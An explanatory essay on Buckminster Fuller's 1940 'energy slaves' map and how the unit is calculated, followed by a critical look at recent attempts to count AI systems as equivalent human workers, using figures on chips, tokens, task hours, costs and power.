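# Buckminster Fuller's "energy slaves" and the comparison with AI as abundant labor

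## What Fuller counted in 1940 and how the calculation works

An energy slave is a unit equal to the energy that does as much physical work as one human laborer. The American inventor and designer Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) introduced it in 1940, on a world map in the business magazine *Fortune*. He wanted to show how much work industry got from fuel and falling water, and how unequally that work was distributed around the world. Later writers have mostly used the unit to explain how heavily modern life depends on fossil fuels. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have compared AI's supply of mental work in bulk to the physical work engines once supplied, though few of them name Fuller. The 1940 calculation is still the simplest example of counting machines as people, and its problems are fairly easy to find.

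Fuller is best known for the geodesic dome, a light frame of triangles that needs no columns inside, according to a biographical note in the Online Archive of California. The dome came after the Second World War. In the 1930s he wrote about housing for *Fortune*, and from 1938 to 1940 he was the magazine's science and technology consultant, gathering statistics on the world economy. That work convinced him that tonnage was no longer a good measure of an industrial economy and that energy was a better one, because manufacturers were doing more and more with less material.

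### The map and its date

AbeBooks' *World Energy*, a bookseller's listing, describes an 11-by-14-inch color print with the United States in the middle, in the lightest shade, and the edges fading to deep blue. According to Neatline Maps' *World Energy*, a map dealer's description, each white dot on the print stands for 1% of the world's people and each red dot for 1% of its "inanimate energy slaves". Europe has nearly equal numbers of red and white dots, but the United States has 54 of the 100 red dots, which far outnumber the white ones there.

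Sources give different dates for the map. Neatline Maps dates it to 1939. Rawes (2018), in *Insecure Predictions*, an essay on Fuller's energy maps, gives September 1940. *Hubbert's Peak, Eneropa, and the Visualization of Renewable Energy*, an essay on how architects have pictured energy, gives February 1940, as does Gottlieb (2020) in *Energy Slave Token*, an art project that converts working hours into lumps of bitumen. February 1940 is almost certainly right. In a 1970s lecture published by the Buckminster Fuller Institute, Fuller referred listeners to *Fortune*'s tenth-anniversary issue of 1940 for the figures, and the magazine's first issue came out in February 1930. A text issued with Fuller's 1954 world map, which Keyes reproduces, also dates the energy map to 1940, so 1939 looks like a mistake.

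### The calculation

A small box in the lower left corner of the map explains the method. Fuller divided all the energy that "industrialized man" consumed from mineral sources (coal, oil and gas) and water power by the energy that one person puts out in a year. The total leaves out firewood, wind and draft animals, which poorer countries relied on heavily. PBS's *Energy Consumption*, a page on American energy use in the twentieth century, includes horses, oxen and windmills among the energy slaves of low-energy societies. That broader definition would have made the map somewhat less lopsided.

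Between the total and the division there has to be an allowance for losses. Burning coal releases heat, and an engine turns only some of that heat into motion; the rest goes up the chimney or warms the machine. The part that ends up moving or changing something is the useful work, and only useful work is comparable to what a laborer does with a shovel. Written out, the calculation is:

energy slaves = (energy consumed × share that becomes useful work) ÷ (work one person does in a year)

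In Fuller's day, a small share of the energy people consumed was converted into useful energy. Smil (2017) puts the average efficiency of the world's energy use at no more than 20% in 1900 and over 35% in 1950 in *Fossil-Fueled Civilization*.

Later accounts of the map report 36 billion energy slaves for a world population of 2.125 billion, or 17 per person, with 20 billion of them in the United States. These numbers are consistent with the map's dots, each of which represents one percent of the world total, or about 21 million people and 360 million energy slaves. The figures that Neatline Maps gives as world totals, "just over 21 million" and "almost 400 million", can only be the values of a single dot. The United States' 54% share of 36 billion is 19.4 billion, close to the reported 20 billion.

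The map mainly showed how unevenly energy slaves were distributed, which can't be seen from the average of 17 per person. The United States had about 132 million people in 1940, or six of the hundred white dots. Its 20 billion energy slaves came to about 150 per person. The other two billion people in the world had about 8 each.

Fuller recalled *Fortune*'s figures differently in the lecture, as 39 energy slaves per American, or nearly 200 for a family of five. The map gives roughly four times as many per American. Fuller may have been thinking of a later number, since 39 is close to the world average in the 1950 version of the count. Rawes reports that in this version, 85.5 billion energy slaves divided by 2.25 billion people gave 38 each. The total had grown 2.4 times in ten years while the population grew by 6%, so some of the increase may come from a change of method.

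The 1950 map also gives a figure of 347 energy slaves for the United States. This makes more sense as a number per person than as the number needed by a standard American household, which is how Rawes reads it. Multiplied by the 151 million Americans of 1950, it comes to about 60% of the world total, close to the 54% of 1940. If the figure were per household, the American share would be below a fifth.

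### How much work is one worker?

The terms in the formula all come from energy statistics except the last, for which people have chosen very different values.

The definition that can be traced to Fuller's own writing is in foot-pounds (one foot-pound is the work of lifting a pound by a foot). PBS gives it as a hard-working man doing 150,000 foot-pounds a day, 250 days a year, which is about 200 kilojoules a day and 50 megajoules a year. PBS quotes a passage on energy slaves from "Document 1", an inventory of world resources. Fuller wrote the inventory with John McHale in 1963, according to the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *World Design Science Decade* (2023).

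Over an eight-hour day, 200 kilojoules works out at 7 watts, which is very low for a human worker. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, puts the output of a laborer working all day at a twentieth of a horsepower, or 37 watts, which is five times as much. Some accounts say Fuller defined an energy slave as 3 kilowatt-hours of work per 40-hour week, or 75 watts, the same figure Gottlieb's art project uses. A Swiss exhibition in 2001 defined it as 100 watts day and night, all year, which no person could sustain.

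Stuart McMillen's *Energy Slaves*, a long comic about Fuller, puts the average man's work at 2,000 kilojoules a day, a figure Fuller supposedly got from tests on soldiers in the American, Swiss and German armies. An earlier extract gives 200 kilojoules in the same scene, which almost exactly matches Fuller's figure in foot-pounds. The finished comic multiplies the number by ten but still attributes it to Fuller. As a result, a full 60-liter tank of gasoline holds 4 energy slaves instead of 40. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Bucky Fuller's energy slaves gets webcomic treatment* (2018) repeats the finished comic's claim that a year of human work equals 14 liters of gasoline. By the definition in "Document 1", a year of work equals about a liter and a half.

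The table shows how these choices change the count if machines do 20,000 megajoules of useful work a year for each person in a country. It also includes a definition from Energy Skeptic, a website on fossil fuel depletion, in which the worker does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work every day of the year.

| Definition of one worker | Megajoules a year | Energy slaves per person |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 foot-pounds a day, 250 days (Fuller, as given by PBS) | about 50 | about 400 |
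| A twentieth of a horsepower, 8 hours a day, 250 days (power from The Engines of Our Ingenuity) | about 270 | 74 |
| 2,000 kilojoules a day, 250 days (McMillen) | 500 | 40 |
| 3 kilowatt-hours a week, 50 weeks (also credited to Fuller) | 540 | 37 |
| 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, 365 days (Energy Skeptic) | about 790 | 25 |
| 100 watts day and night (Swiss exhibition) | about 3,150 | 6 |

So the same machines doing the same work count as 6 servants or 400, depending on which human worker they are compared with. The ratio between two countries stays the same as long as both counts use the same worker, so this choice does not affect the contrast between America and everywhere else on the 1940 map.

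The allowance for losses can distort the count just as badly. Energy Skeptic reports recent estimates of 200 to 8,000 energy slaves per American. The top figure matches the one PBS gives for the end of the twentieth century, using Fuller's worker. Eight thousand of those workers would do about 400 gigajoules of work a year (a gigajoule is a thousand megajoules), which is more than the total energy used per American. The same PBS page puts that total at 351 million British thermal units in 1973, or about 370 gigajoules, with little change afterwards. The 8,000 figure therefore cannot include any deduction for losses. Energy Skeptic's own calculation has a milder form of the same problem. It divides all the energy in the oil that the world produced in 2024 by one person's output and gets 250 billion people, without subtracting the energy that engines waste.

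Fuller could have used a different worker for the 1940 map in *Fortune*, since "Document 1" came out 23 years later. As a rough check, if each of the 150 energy slaves per American did 50 megajoules of work, the useful work came to about 7.7 gigajoules per person. PBS says that American energy use per person nearly tripled between 1900 and 1997, so the 1940 total was probably between 125 and 370 gigajoules per person. Fuller would then have counted only 2 to 6% of the energy as useful, far below Smil's averages. With the 540-megajoule worker, the useful share would be about 22 to 65%, which looks much more normal.

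Fuller assumed either a very weak worker and very large losses, or a stronger worker and ordinary losses. The first seems more likely, because his later text uses the weak worker. If so, the figure of 17 energy slaves per person depends on two extreme assumptions with opposite effects, since the weak worker raises the count and the large losses lower it.

Whichever worker is used for the comparison, an energy slave equals a human only in the quantity of work, and Fuller knew this. In the passage that PBS quotes from "Document 1", he says that energy slaves do only the foot-pounds of humans but are "enormously more effective", because they can work at 5,000°F, without sleep, and to a tolerance of ten-thousandths of an inch. No number of laborers can smelt steel with their arms or carry a jet across the Atlantic. The same caution applies to any worker equivalent, meaning any count that states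 the output of machines as the number of people who would be needed to produce it.

### What the unit was for

The number is rough, but precision was never really its purpose. McMillen, in *Hidden in plain sight*, an essay that accompanies the comic, argues that kilojoules and megawatts are too abstract for most people to picture, whereas everyone knows how an hour of shoveling feels. People notice the energy around them mainly when it stops, in a blackout or a fuel shortage. Describing that energy as a crowd of workers makes it possible to imagine and leads people to ask who has how many.

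Fuller cared most about that second question. In the lecture, he started from early American records. In 1810 the country had about a million families and about a million enslaved people, one for each family on average, though very few families owned anyone. By his reckoning, the average family in 1940 had nearly 200 energy slaves, and no human being had to be the "muscle machine". (Rawes, among others, finds the word "slave" disturbing.) Fuller then subtracted all the energy going into war preparations, which left about 100 energy slaves per family. He made that the threshold for what the lecture calls a "have" family, one with a comfortable standard of living.

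Fuller used the map and this threshold to make a forecast. Less than 1% of humanity lived in "have" families in 1900, and 28% did by 1951. Fuller drew a curve through three such points, extended it, and concluded that half of humanity would cross the line in the early 1970s and all of it by 2000. Fuller thought the halfway mark mattered because the majority would then be inclined to help the rest rise and would have no reason to bring down those at the top. Three points are very weak evidence for a fifty-year forecast, and Fuller's later claim that the curve was exactly on schedule in 1970 is hard to take at face value.

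The 1950 average of thirty-eight energy slaves per person comes to 190 for a family of five, almost twice the threshold for a "have" family. If the two figures are comparable, the world already had enough energy slaves for every family to be a "have" family, and Fuller counted fewer than three in ten in those years because the energy slaves were unevenly distributed.

Later writers adopted the unit but mostly reversed its message. The chemist Alfred Ubbelohde used it in his 1963 book *Man and Energy*, and the physicist Hans-Peter Dürr brought it into German debates. The energy consultant Jean-Marc Jancovici popularized it in France. He concludes that, in physical terms, factory workers, cleaners and supermarket cashiers live unsustainably, as do billionaires and royalty. Fuller saw a rising number of energy slaves per person as a sign that poverty was ending, whereas Jancovici uses the number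 to measure how much people stand to lose and how much carbon they burn in the meantime.

McMillen's comic gives the warning at the greatest length. It presents coal, oil and gas as stored sunlight that can be used only once, and it discusses net energy, which is the energy left after subtracting what was used to get it. By the comic's figures, one energy slave sent to drill for oil brought back 100 in the early 1900s, but closer to 10 by the early 2000s. If the ratio fell to one, extracting fuel would use up all the energy it produced. McMillen acknowledges in an essay that the net energy argument goes beyond what Fuller wrote about. Fuller did worry about waste, and in the comic he compares burning fossil fuels to burning down the house to keep the family warm. But Fuller, who forecast 100 energy slaves for every family on Earth, expected good design to stretch the supply.

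McMillen also writes that our ancestors were both the mind and the muscle that acted on the physical world, while today "we are essentially just the mind". Writers who extend the parallel to AI think that machines are now taking on the mind's part as well. Following their argument requires a few terms. Cognitive labor is thinking work that people are or could be paid for, such as writing software or reading a medical scan. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person spelling out each one. Inference means running a trained AI model to get work from it, as opposed to training it. Economists call a machine a substitute for workers if it lowers demand for them, and a complement if it raises demand.

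## Who applies the comparison to AI, and what they conclude

Only a few writers have compared Fuller's energy slaves to AI, most of them in passing. The bigger claims come from people who borrow the idea of a machine workforce, often without naming Fuller. Some of them expect cheap mental work to make the world rich, as cheap physical work did, while others expect it to use up the planet's resources faster.

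### Fuller on computers

In his short 1969 book *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, Fuller called the computer "an imitation human brain". He thought only its capacity, speed, stamina and ability to work in conditions that people can't survive were new. He had listed almost the same advantages for energy slaves six years earlier in "Document 1". He saw every tool as a function of the human body that people had moved outside it and made stronger, so a cup extended the hands and a computer extended the brain.

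Fuller was interested in computers mainly because he worried about specialization. He believed that species and tribes died out when they became too specialized, and that universities were pushing everyone else the same way. One of his examples is a marsh bird whose beak grew longer over generations as the water receded, until the beak made the bird too heavy to fly away from a fire. He saw the computer as a "superspecialist" that could sort pink from blue day and night. He expected it to take over the narrow work and force people to think broadly again. He even hoped rival political leaders would accept a computer's answers, because they could do so without losing face.

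He therefore welcomed automation, including the loss of jobs. He proposed giving anyone who became unemployed a lifelong fellowship for research or "just simple thinking", and guessed that one breakthrough per 100,000 fellows would more than pay for the other 99,999. He expected some fellows to go fishing, which he considered a good way to think. He expected these steps within ten years. He thought machines would multiply physical wealth, but that "humans alone can foresee, integrate, and anticipate the new tasks".

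Fuller came close to connecting this with energy slaves. In the book, he retells the story of American families and enslaved people in 1810. He uses that story to introduce energy slaves in the 1970s lecture, but in the book it leads to the growth of American wealth in dollars. When he discusses computers in the book, he doesn't estimate how many clerks or brains a machine replaces.

The blog post *Futurism II* (2004) discusses energy slaves and AI together. The blogger argues that slave owners depended on people intelligent enough to understand what a master wanted, and sometimes to plot an escape. Counting in joules leaves out this intelligence, but a high standard of living also requires the ability to direct energy intelligently. The blogger reads Fuller as introducing the computer at this point, while believing it would not match the human mind. The line about "humans alone" supports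 that reading, although the blogger doesn't cite a specific text. The post is dated in calling AI a disappointment and expecting more from human minds connected by networks. But Fuller's count does omit intelligence, and later writers add it as a second workforce of thinking machines.

### The ecological version

Nate Hagens left Wall Street to study energy and now hosts *The Great Simplification*, a podcast about energy, ecology and the economy. By his count, coal, oil and gas do the work of 500 billion people, alongside about 5 billion human workers. The calculation appears in The Great Simplification's *Energy Blind*, an annotated history of energy use in which Hagens credits Fuller with the idea. It has two steps:

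1,700 kilowatt-hours per barrel of oil ÷ 0.6 per working day ÷ 250 days × 0.4 = about 4.5 years of labor

4.5 years × 100 billion barrels a year = 450 billion workers

Hagens multiplies by 0.4 because he assumes that machines waste 60% of the energy in the fuel. About 35 billion of the barrels are oil, and the rest are coal and gas converted into barrels. He then rounds 450 billion up to 500 billion "for artistic simplicity". An earlier version, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Economies Are Completely Dependent on Energy*, used 110 billion barrels for 2018 and needed almost no rounding.

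Hagens's calculation is more careful than most counts of energy slaves. His worker produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, five days a week, and the weekly total of 3 kilowatt-hours matches one of the two figures that people attribute to Fuller. His 40% efficiency is close to Smil's figure for the world in 1950. Energy Skeptic uses the same energy per barrel and the same daily output but gets 7.76 years of labor per barrel, because it assumes that the man works every day of the year and leaves out energy losses.

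The estimate is still very rough. Hagens (2026), in *Oil 101*, says that a barrel replaces one to 20 years of labor, depending on the task and the worker, and uses five. For 100 billion barrels, that range gives 100 billion to 2 trillion workers.

Hagens uses the count of energy slaves to argue that economists have misunderstood where modern wealth came from. A barrel of oil costs about $100 and does five years' worth of human labor, yet in standard economic theory, its value is its price. He recalls that his three Nobel Prize-winning professors at the University of Chicago never mentioned energy as contributing to productivity. In his account, people credited human ingenuity for growth that came largely from a one-time stock of fuel. But the labor comparison exaggerates what the oil is worth, because nobody would pay five years' wages for the driving that a barrel makes possible.

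Hagens added AI to the count in January 2025. The notes to his solo episode of The Great Simplification, *Artificial Intelligence and the Lost Ark*, list "100 billion human brain equivalents added to our workforce" right after the 500 billion fossil workers. His team marked the figure as an internal estimate, with "details and supporting logic forthcoming". Resilience's repost, published under the same title a few days later, includes the same remark.

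A year later, Hagens devoted an episode to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data center, and Hagens asks listeners to picture its 50 million inhabitants, slightly more than the population of Spain. He says AI will add "cognitive worker equivalents" to the 500 billion fossil workers, but this time he doesn't say how many. The notes in Resilience's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) link to a source for the fossil workers but not for the AI workers. The details Hagens promised are hard to find, if he ever published them. It's also unclear how the 50 million geniuses relate to the 100 billion brains, a number 2,000 times as large. Amodei's geniuses work faster than people and could fill more than one data center, which would explain some of the difference.

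Hagens's conclusion doesn't depend much on the number. He describes the world economy as a "superorganism" in which billions of people organize themselves around profit, and the system turns whatever energy and technology it gets into more growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) discusses what AI would do to such a system. Hagens compared AI to the turbo button in a video game, saying it would make everything faster and more efficient and increase the economy's carbon emissions.

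Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on catastrophic risks, argued that once a technology gives its users an advantage, everyone who competes with them has to adopt it. His example was the plow. Some cultures hunted buffalo but believed in the animal's spirit, and they would not castrate one and whip it across a field all day. The cultures that did so produced more food, had larger populations, and eventually displaced the others. If he is right, a country that used AI only for conservation would fall behind one that used it for growth.

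By 2026, Hagens had also turned to the physical resources AI needs. The "country of geniuses" in Amodei's essay would require copper, silver, water and power, but Hagens found almost nothing about these in the essay. Amodei imagines economic growth of 10 to 20% a year, which would double the world economy every four to seven years, and Hagens doubts that this is physically possible. He suspects that the geniuses would bring humanity to its limits faster, because people would use a better tool for the goals they already have.

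The weakest step in the ecological version is the claim that more thinking leads to more extraction. Thinking can also save material. Fuller hoped engineers would use it to raise "the performance per pound of the world's resources" until there was enough for everyone. Hagens can reply that engineers have been doing this for two centuries while total consumption kept rising. His case would still be stronger with an estimate of how much extra fuel or metal AI leads people to use.

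### The optimistic version

The fullest hopeful account is *The Cognitive Revolution*, a 2026 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It divides all work into physical and cognitive. Over about two centuries, physical work went from 99% done by people and animals to 99.9% done by machines. A hundred years ago, people did 99% of cognitive work, and Sequoia Capital expects machines to do 99.9% of it in the near future. People wouldn't have to think any less for this to happen, because machines would add so much more cognitive work.

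The argument is based on prices. Engines made physical work cheap, and people then used it for things nobody had been able to afford, such as shipping strawberries across the world in January. The price of thinking is now falling even faster. Most problems get no attention because attention is expensive. A radiologist has only minutes for a scan, and nobody investigates a disease with very few patients. On this view, AI will mostly do work that nobody does today.

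Sequoia Capital doesn't explain how it got its percentages. A machine share of 99.9% means about a thousand units of machine work for each unit of human work, whereas Hagens's hundred fossil workers per living worker would make the share 99%. The two figures can be reconciled because Hagens counts all 5 billion workers as manual laborers, though many have desk jobs. The percentages for thinking are harder to interpret because Sequoia Capital counts payroll processing and route planning by computer as cognitive work.

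Linus Lee made a similar argument in *Like rocks, like water* (2024), using energy as the example. When energy came from human bodies, getting more of it meant having more people or working them harder. Someone living then who heard that people would one day have a billion times more energy might have imagined a billion times more of the same goods. Instead, people invented trains and electric light, and much of today's energy goes to activities that didn't exist in their current form back then. Lee expects the same of intelligence, which would make most of its future uses impossible to foresee.

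Lee also compares human labor to rocks, which vary in size and shape, and mechanized supply to water, which is uniform. A million pebbles can't do the job of a boulder, but twice as much water does twice as much work. If AI becomes like water, counting "workers" may be a poor way to describe it, even for someone who accepts the parallel with engines.

Another investor, Vinod Khosla, uses the parallel to explain why AI differs from the technologies he built his career on. He co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was part of the team that invested in the browser company Netscape. In *AI*, an essay on whether the technology leads to dystopia or utopia, he describes microprocessors, the internet and mobile phones as tools for the brain to use. He argues that AI multiplies the brain itself, as steam engines multiplied muscle. Before engines, people had levers and pulleys, but the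 energy still came from their own bodies or from animals. He expects nearly free doctors and tutors for everyone, and perhaps a three-day working week, if governments share out the gains.

Lee and Sequoia Capital don't mention Fuller, and neither does Khosla when he compares AI to engines. All three use only the general parallel between muscle and mind. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, comes closest to applying Fuller's unit to AI. In his 2025 book chapter *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he starts from a laborer who exerts 100 watts. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, the equivalent of 100 servants working night and day for every person. Crawford proposes adding 100 AI assistants per person to manage people's affairs and research their questions. He names Fuller only in an endnote, as an early source for a comparison he heard from the writer Alex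 Epstein.

He also works out when the assistants might arrive:

- A human brain does roughly one petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations.
- At the end of 2024, all the chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could do 3.9 million petaflops per second, and this capacity was doubling every ten months.
- If the United States has about 40% of the world's AI computing, it will reach 100 brains per person in roughly 2037.

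Crawford's count of 100 energy servants makes no allowance for losses, because it is based on the 10 kilowatts of total energy used per American. Applying Hagens's 40% efficiency would reduce the count to about 40. The AI figure has a similar flaw, because it measures how much the chips can calculate, not how much useful thinking they produce.

The same method gives a rough check on Hagens's unexplained estimate. At one petaflop per second for each brain, the Nvidia chips of 2024 equaled about 4 million brains. Reaching 100 billion would take between 14 and 15 doublings, or about twelve years, which also leads to 2037. Hagens may have reached his number some other way, but a calculation like Crawford's would produce a number of about the same size.

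Crawford gives a better reason than the investors do for thinking that quantity matters. Much invention is a search through many possibilities. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the light bulb filament, and Selman Waksman's method for finding antibiotics involved screening more than ten thousand strains of microbes. A large supply of ordinary, reliable thinking would speed up this kind of research even if no AI ever had a brilliant idea. People would move up to managing teams of AI agents, and might eventually act as something like a board of directors for the whole economy. Crawford thinks the change will probably take decades, and he warns that people could lose control by letting AI decide for them.

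Sequoia Capital and Khosla have a financial interest in this comparison, because venture capital firms earn money when the young companies they own gain value, and AI companies gain value if people believe they are the new steam engine. Amodei has an interest too, since his company sells the AI he describes as geniuses. These interests are a reason to look for the calculation behind a figure such as 99.9%, but they don't make the argument wrong, and Khosla himself writes that most AI ventures will lose money. Hagens runs a non-profit institute and has no comparable stake in AI, though he came to the subject as a self-described "peak oil biodiversity systems guy", already convinced that growth was running into limits.

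### Where the two versions part

Hagens and the optimists agree that engines transformed physical work and that AI may change thinking just as much. Hagens and Sequoia Capital also both say that engines made people far richer than their ancestors, and both rely on an observation that the English economist William Stanley Jevons made in 1865. He noted that more efficient steam engines had multiplied Britain's coal consumption instead of reducing it. A better engine needs less coal for each job, so the job gets cheaper and people find more jobs for engines to do. Total consumption rises only if the added work outweighs the savings, so if engines need half as much coal per job, they have to do more than twice as many jobs.

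Sequoia Capital takes Jevons's observation to mean that people will want far more thinking once it costs less. That seems very likely, and it doesn't require the full effect that Jevons described. Hagens needs the stronger claim that cheaper thinking makes people use more fuel and metal. AI's own hardware and electricity account for some of that increase, but most of it would have to come from what people do with the results. A radiologist who spends longer on each scan uses hardly any more copper, but an oil company that gets more out of every well adds directly to carbon emissions. Hagens's notes to the January 2025 episode link to material on AI in the oil and gas industry.

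Crawford and Hagens disagree most sharply about limits. Crawford predicts that "the walls will crumble before we run into them", because a shortage of energy will lead to more efficient chips, and a shortage of chips to better algorithms. He looks forward to "wasting" intelligence on minor tasks, as people now waste energy and materials on plastic trinkets. Hagens sees the trinkets as part of the problem, and thinks ingenuity looked so reliable in the past because the supply of cheap fuel kept growing.

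They also draw different lessons from how machines changed the human body. In *Ultra Processed Information*, Hagens (2026) argues that "armies of machine labor" made people's lives easier but also sedentary, and that "armies of digital cognitive laborers" will do the same to the mind. He argues that if AI does people's research and writing, they will lose the ability to do it themselves. Sequoia Capital points out that people freed from physical labor took up marathons and yoga, and that more people play chess now than before a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Both things happened to the body, often in the same countries, as exercise became optional and many people chose not to do it.

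Fuller agreed with parts of both versions. In 1969 he compared fossil fuels to a car battery, which is meant only to start the engine. He said humanity should use them to build machines that run on sunlight, wind and tides, and he was confident that clear thinking would enable everyone to make this change. Crawford shares his confidence in invention. Hagens thinks the change depends at least as much on institutions, such as courts, regulators and the way companies are run.

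## Whether thinking can be counted in workers

Crawford and Hagens both count AI in human brains, which is harder to justify than counting engines in laborers. A laborer and a steam engine can both lift coal out of a mine, and joules measure the work either one does. Fuller could therefore divide the engines' work by a laborer's, although his total depended on how much work he assumed a laborer could do.

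Lifting coal and pulling a train can both be measured in joules, but there is no equivalent unit for the thought that goes into a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis. Thinking also doesn't add up across workers the way carrying a load does, since ten wrong diagnoses can't be added together to make a correct one. Anyone who counts AI workers therefore has to measure something easier to observe, usually computing operations, words, hours or money.

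### Four measures of the same machines

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied several of these measures to the same chips to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could run. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models, enough for about 10 trillion trillion operations a day. If a brain does a million billion operations a second, as Crawford also assumes, those chips can do as many operations as roughly 100,000 brains.

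The number of operations a machine performs measures how much computing it does, which can be a poor guide to how useful the results are. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman recalls that "computer" was once a job for people who did arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as those people did, but this hasn't created billions of times the value of their wages. Extra arithmetic was worth less and less while other work in the economy didn't grow as fast.

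Counting words gives 80 million workers instead of 100,000. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), and Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a long answer isn't necessarily more work than a short one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and it's very unlikely that the amount of research they did grew as much.

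The hours of human work that AI replaces are closer to what an employer wants to know. Epoch AI took these from a study by METR, which tests what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which works out at 2.4 to 24 million workers. This estimate only covers tasks that the AI can finish and that someone has timed people doing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure.

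It's easier to count the hours that agents run, but those hours include failures and waiting. OpenAI's research division runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this doesn't make research three times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post with the company's measurements, also cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as those measurements. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's sessions with its Claude models come from agents waiting for a person, so doubling the number of agents there could mostly leave more of them waiting.

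Money has the advantage that every kind of work has a price, but a job that either a person or an AI could do has two. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging job would cost $50 to $100 with an engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. The job is therefore worth 5 to 100 times as much at the engineer's wage as at the AI's price. Spending is no better as a measure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs. That would pay about 29 engineers $100 an hour for an eight-hour day, but the bill doesn't show whether the agents did that much work.

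Epoch AI combined the word and task counts into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (It describes the brain-based count as 500 times smaller than this estimate, although by its own figures the ratio is about 70.) It limited the claim to tasks AI could already do and didn't conclude that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

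### From watts to brains

Starting from power, as Fuller did, doesn't avoid the problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data center. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated its IT power, which runs the computing equipment but not the cooling, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough for 47 million workers if each needs 20 watts, as a human brain does, but just under a million if each needs a kilowatt, roughly what one high-end AI chip draws.

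Shulman bases his argument on the 20-watt figure. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 200,000 trillion watts, thousands of times what humanity uses. Capturing 5 or 10% of it would give every person about a million watts. If computers were as efficient as brains, that could run 50,000 brain-equivalents per person. Shulman also mentions 10,000 human-sized robots per person, but at 100 watts each they would need another million watts.

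The brain shows that human-level thinking on 20 watts is physically possible, but not whether or when engineers will achieve it. Shulman presents the argument as a hypothetical, and the 47 million workers in Colossus 2 would need hardware that nobody has built.

Shulman also estimates that the 50,000 brains, working around the clock at $100 an hour, would earn about $44 billion a year for each person, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion. This assumes that wages would stay at today's level despite a 50,000-fold increase in the supply of labor. His own account of the history of human computers suggests that wages would fall.

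Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the efficiency of current chips instead. The name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the power they command. Sharma's formula is:

operations per second = total power × share used for computing × operations per joule

Sharma assumes a trillion operations per joule, well below what chip makers advertise, because real systems lose a lot of energy to cooling and moving data. Sharma also assumes that a brain does 10,000 trillion operations a second, ten times Crawford's figure. On these assumptions, matching one brain takes 10 kilowatts, so Colossus 2's equivalent in workers drops to 95,000. Shulman's million watts per person would run 100 brains instead of 50,000.

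The formula is useful for showing how the assumptions interact. It sets an upper limit on the operations that a given supply of energy can power, but it can't show how much useful thinking they produce. Sharma acknowledges this, calling the brain a rough yardstick, and puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 30 to 100. The paper's estimates of today's capacity range from about a million brain-equivalents to tens of millions.

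Sharma concludes that physical capacity isn't the limit on machine thinking, but the numbers support this less well than the paper suggests. Using all of the world's energy for computing, and none for food, heat or transport, would provide 2 billion brain-equivalents, or one for every four people alive. Giving everyone a brain's worth of computing would take much better chips or much more energy.

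Fast growth makes some of these disagreements less important than they look. Using Sharma's estimate for the brain in Crawford's forecast would cut every count by a factor of ten, but with a doubling every ten months, Crawford's date would only move from 2037 to about 2040.

### What agents manage on real tasks

The capacity of chips to run AI agents can be measured without comparing them to the brain. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip does inference. Raw speed isn't enough, because a chip has to fetch the model and the conversation from memory for each new token, and a fast processor can sit idle in the meantime. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also counts memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while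 plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The growth rate therefore depends on the measure, whereas a count of energy slaves grows at the same rate whichever worker is used as the unit.

The choice of AI model matters even more. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of high-speed memory to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 through 2027, and estimated how many agents each chip could run. With the best models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the same chips running a cheaper model could match the hours of 8 billion. These estimates cover only hours, and Li and Bye note that the quality of the work varies.

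In a follow-up post in November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

A million agents that succeed a quarter of the time aren't the same as 250,000 good engineers. Someone has to check which attempts succeeded, and running a failed task again only helps if the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. Being good at one task also can't make up for being bad at another. If a project is half monitoring and half writing code, an unlimited supply of perfect monitoring agents would make it at most twice as fast. Energy doesn't have this problem, because a surplus from one power station can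 cover a shortage at another.

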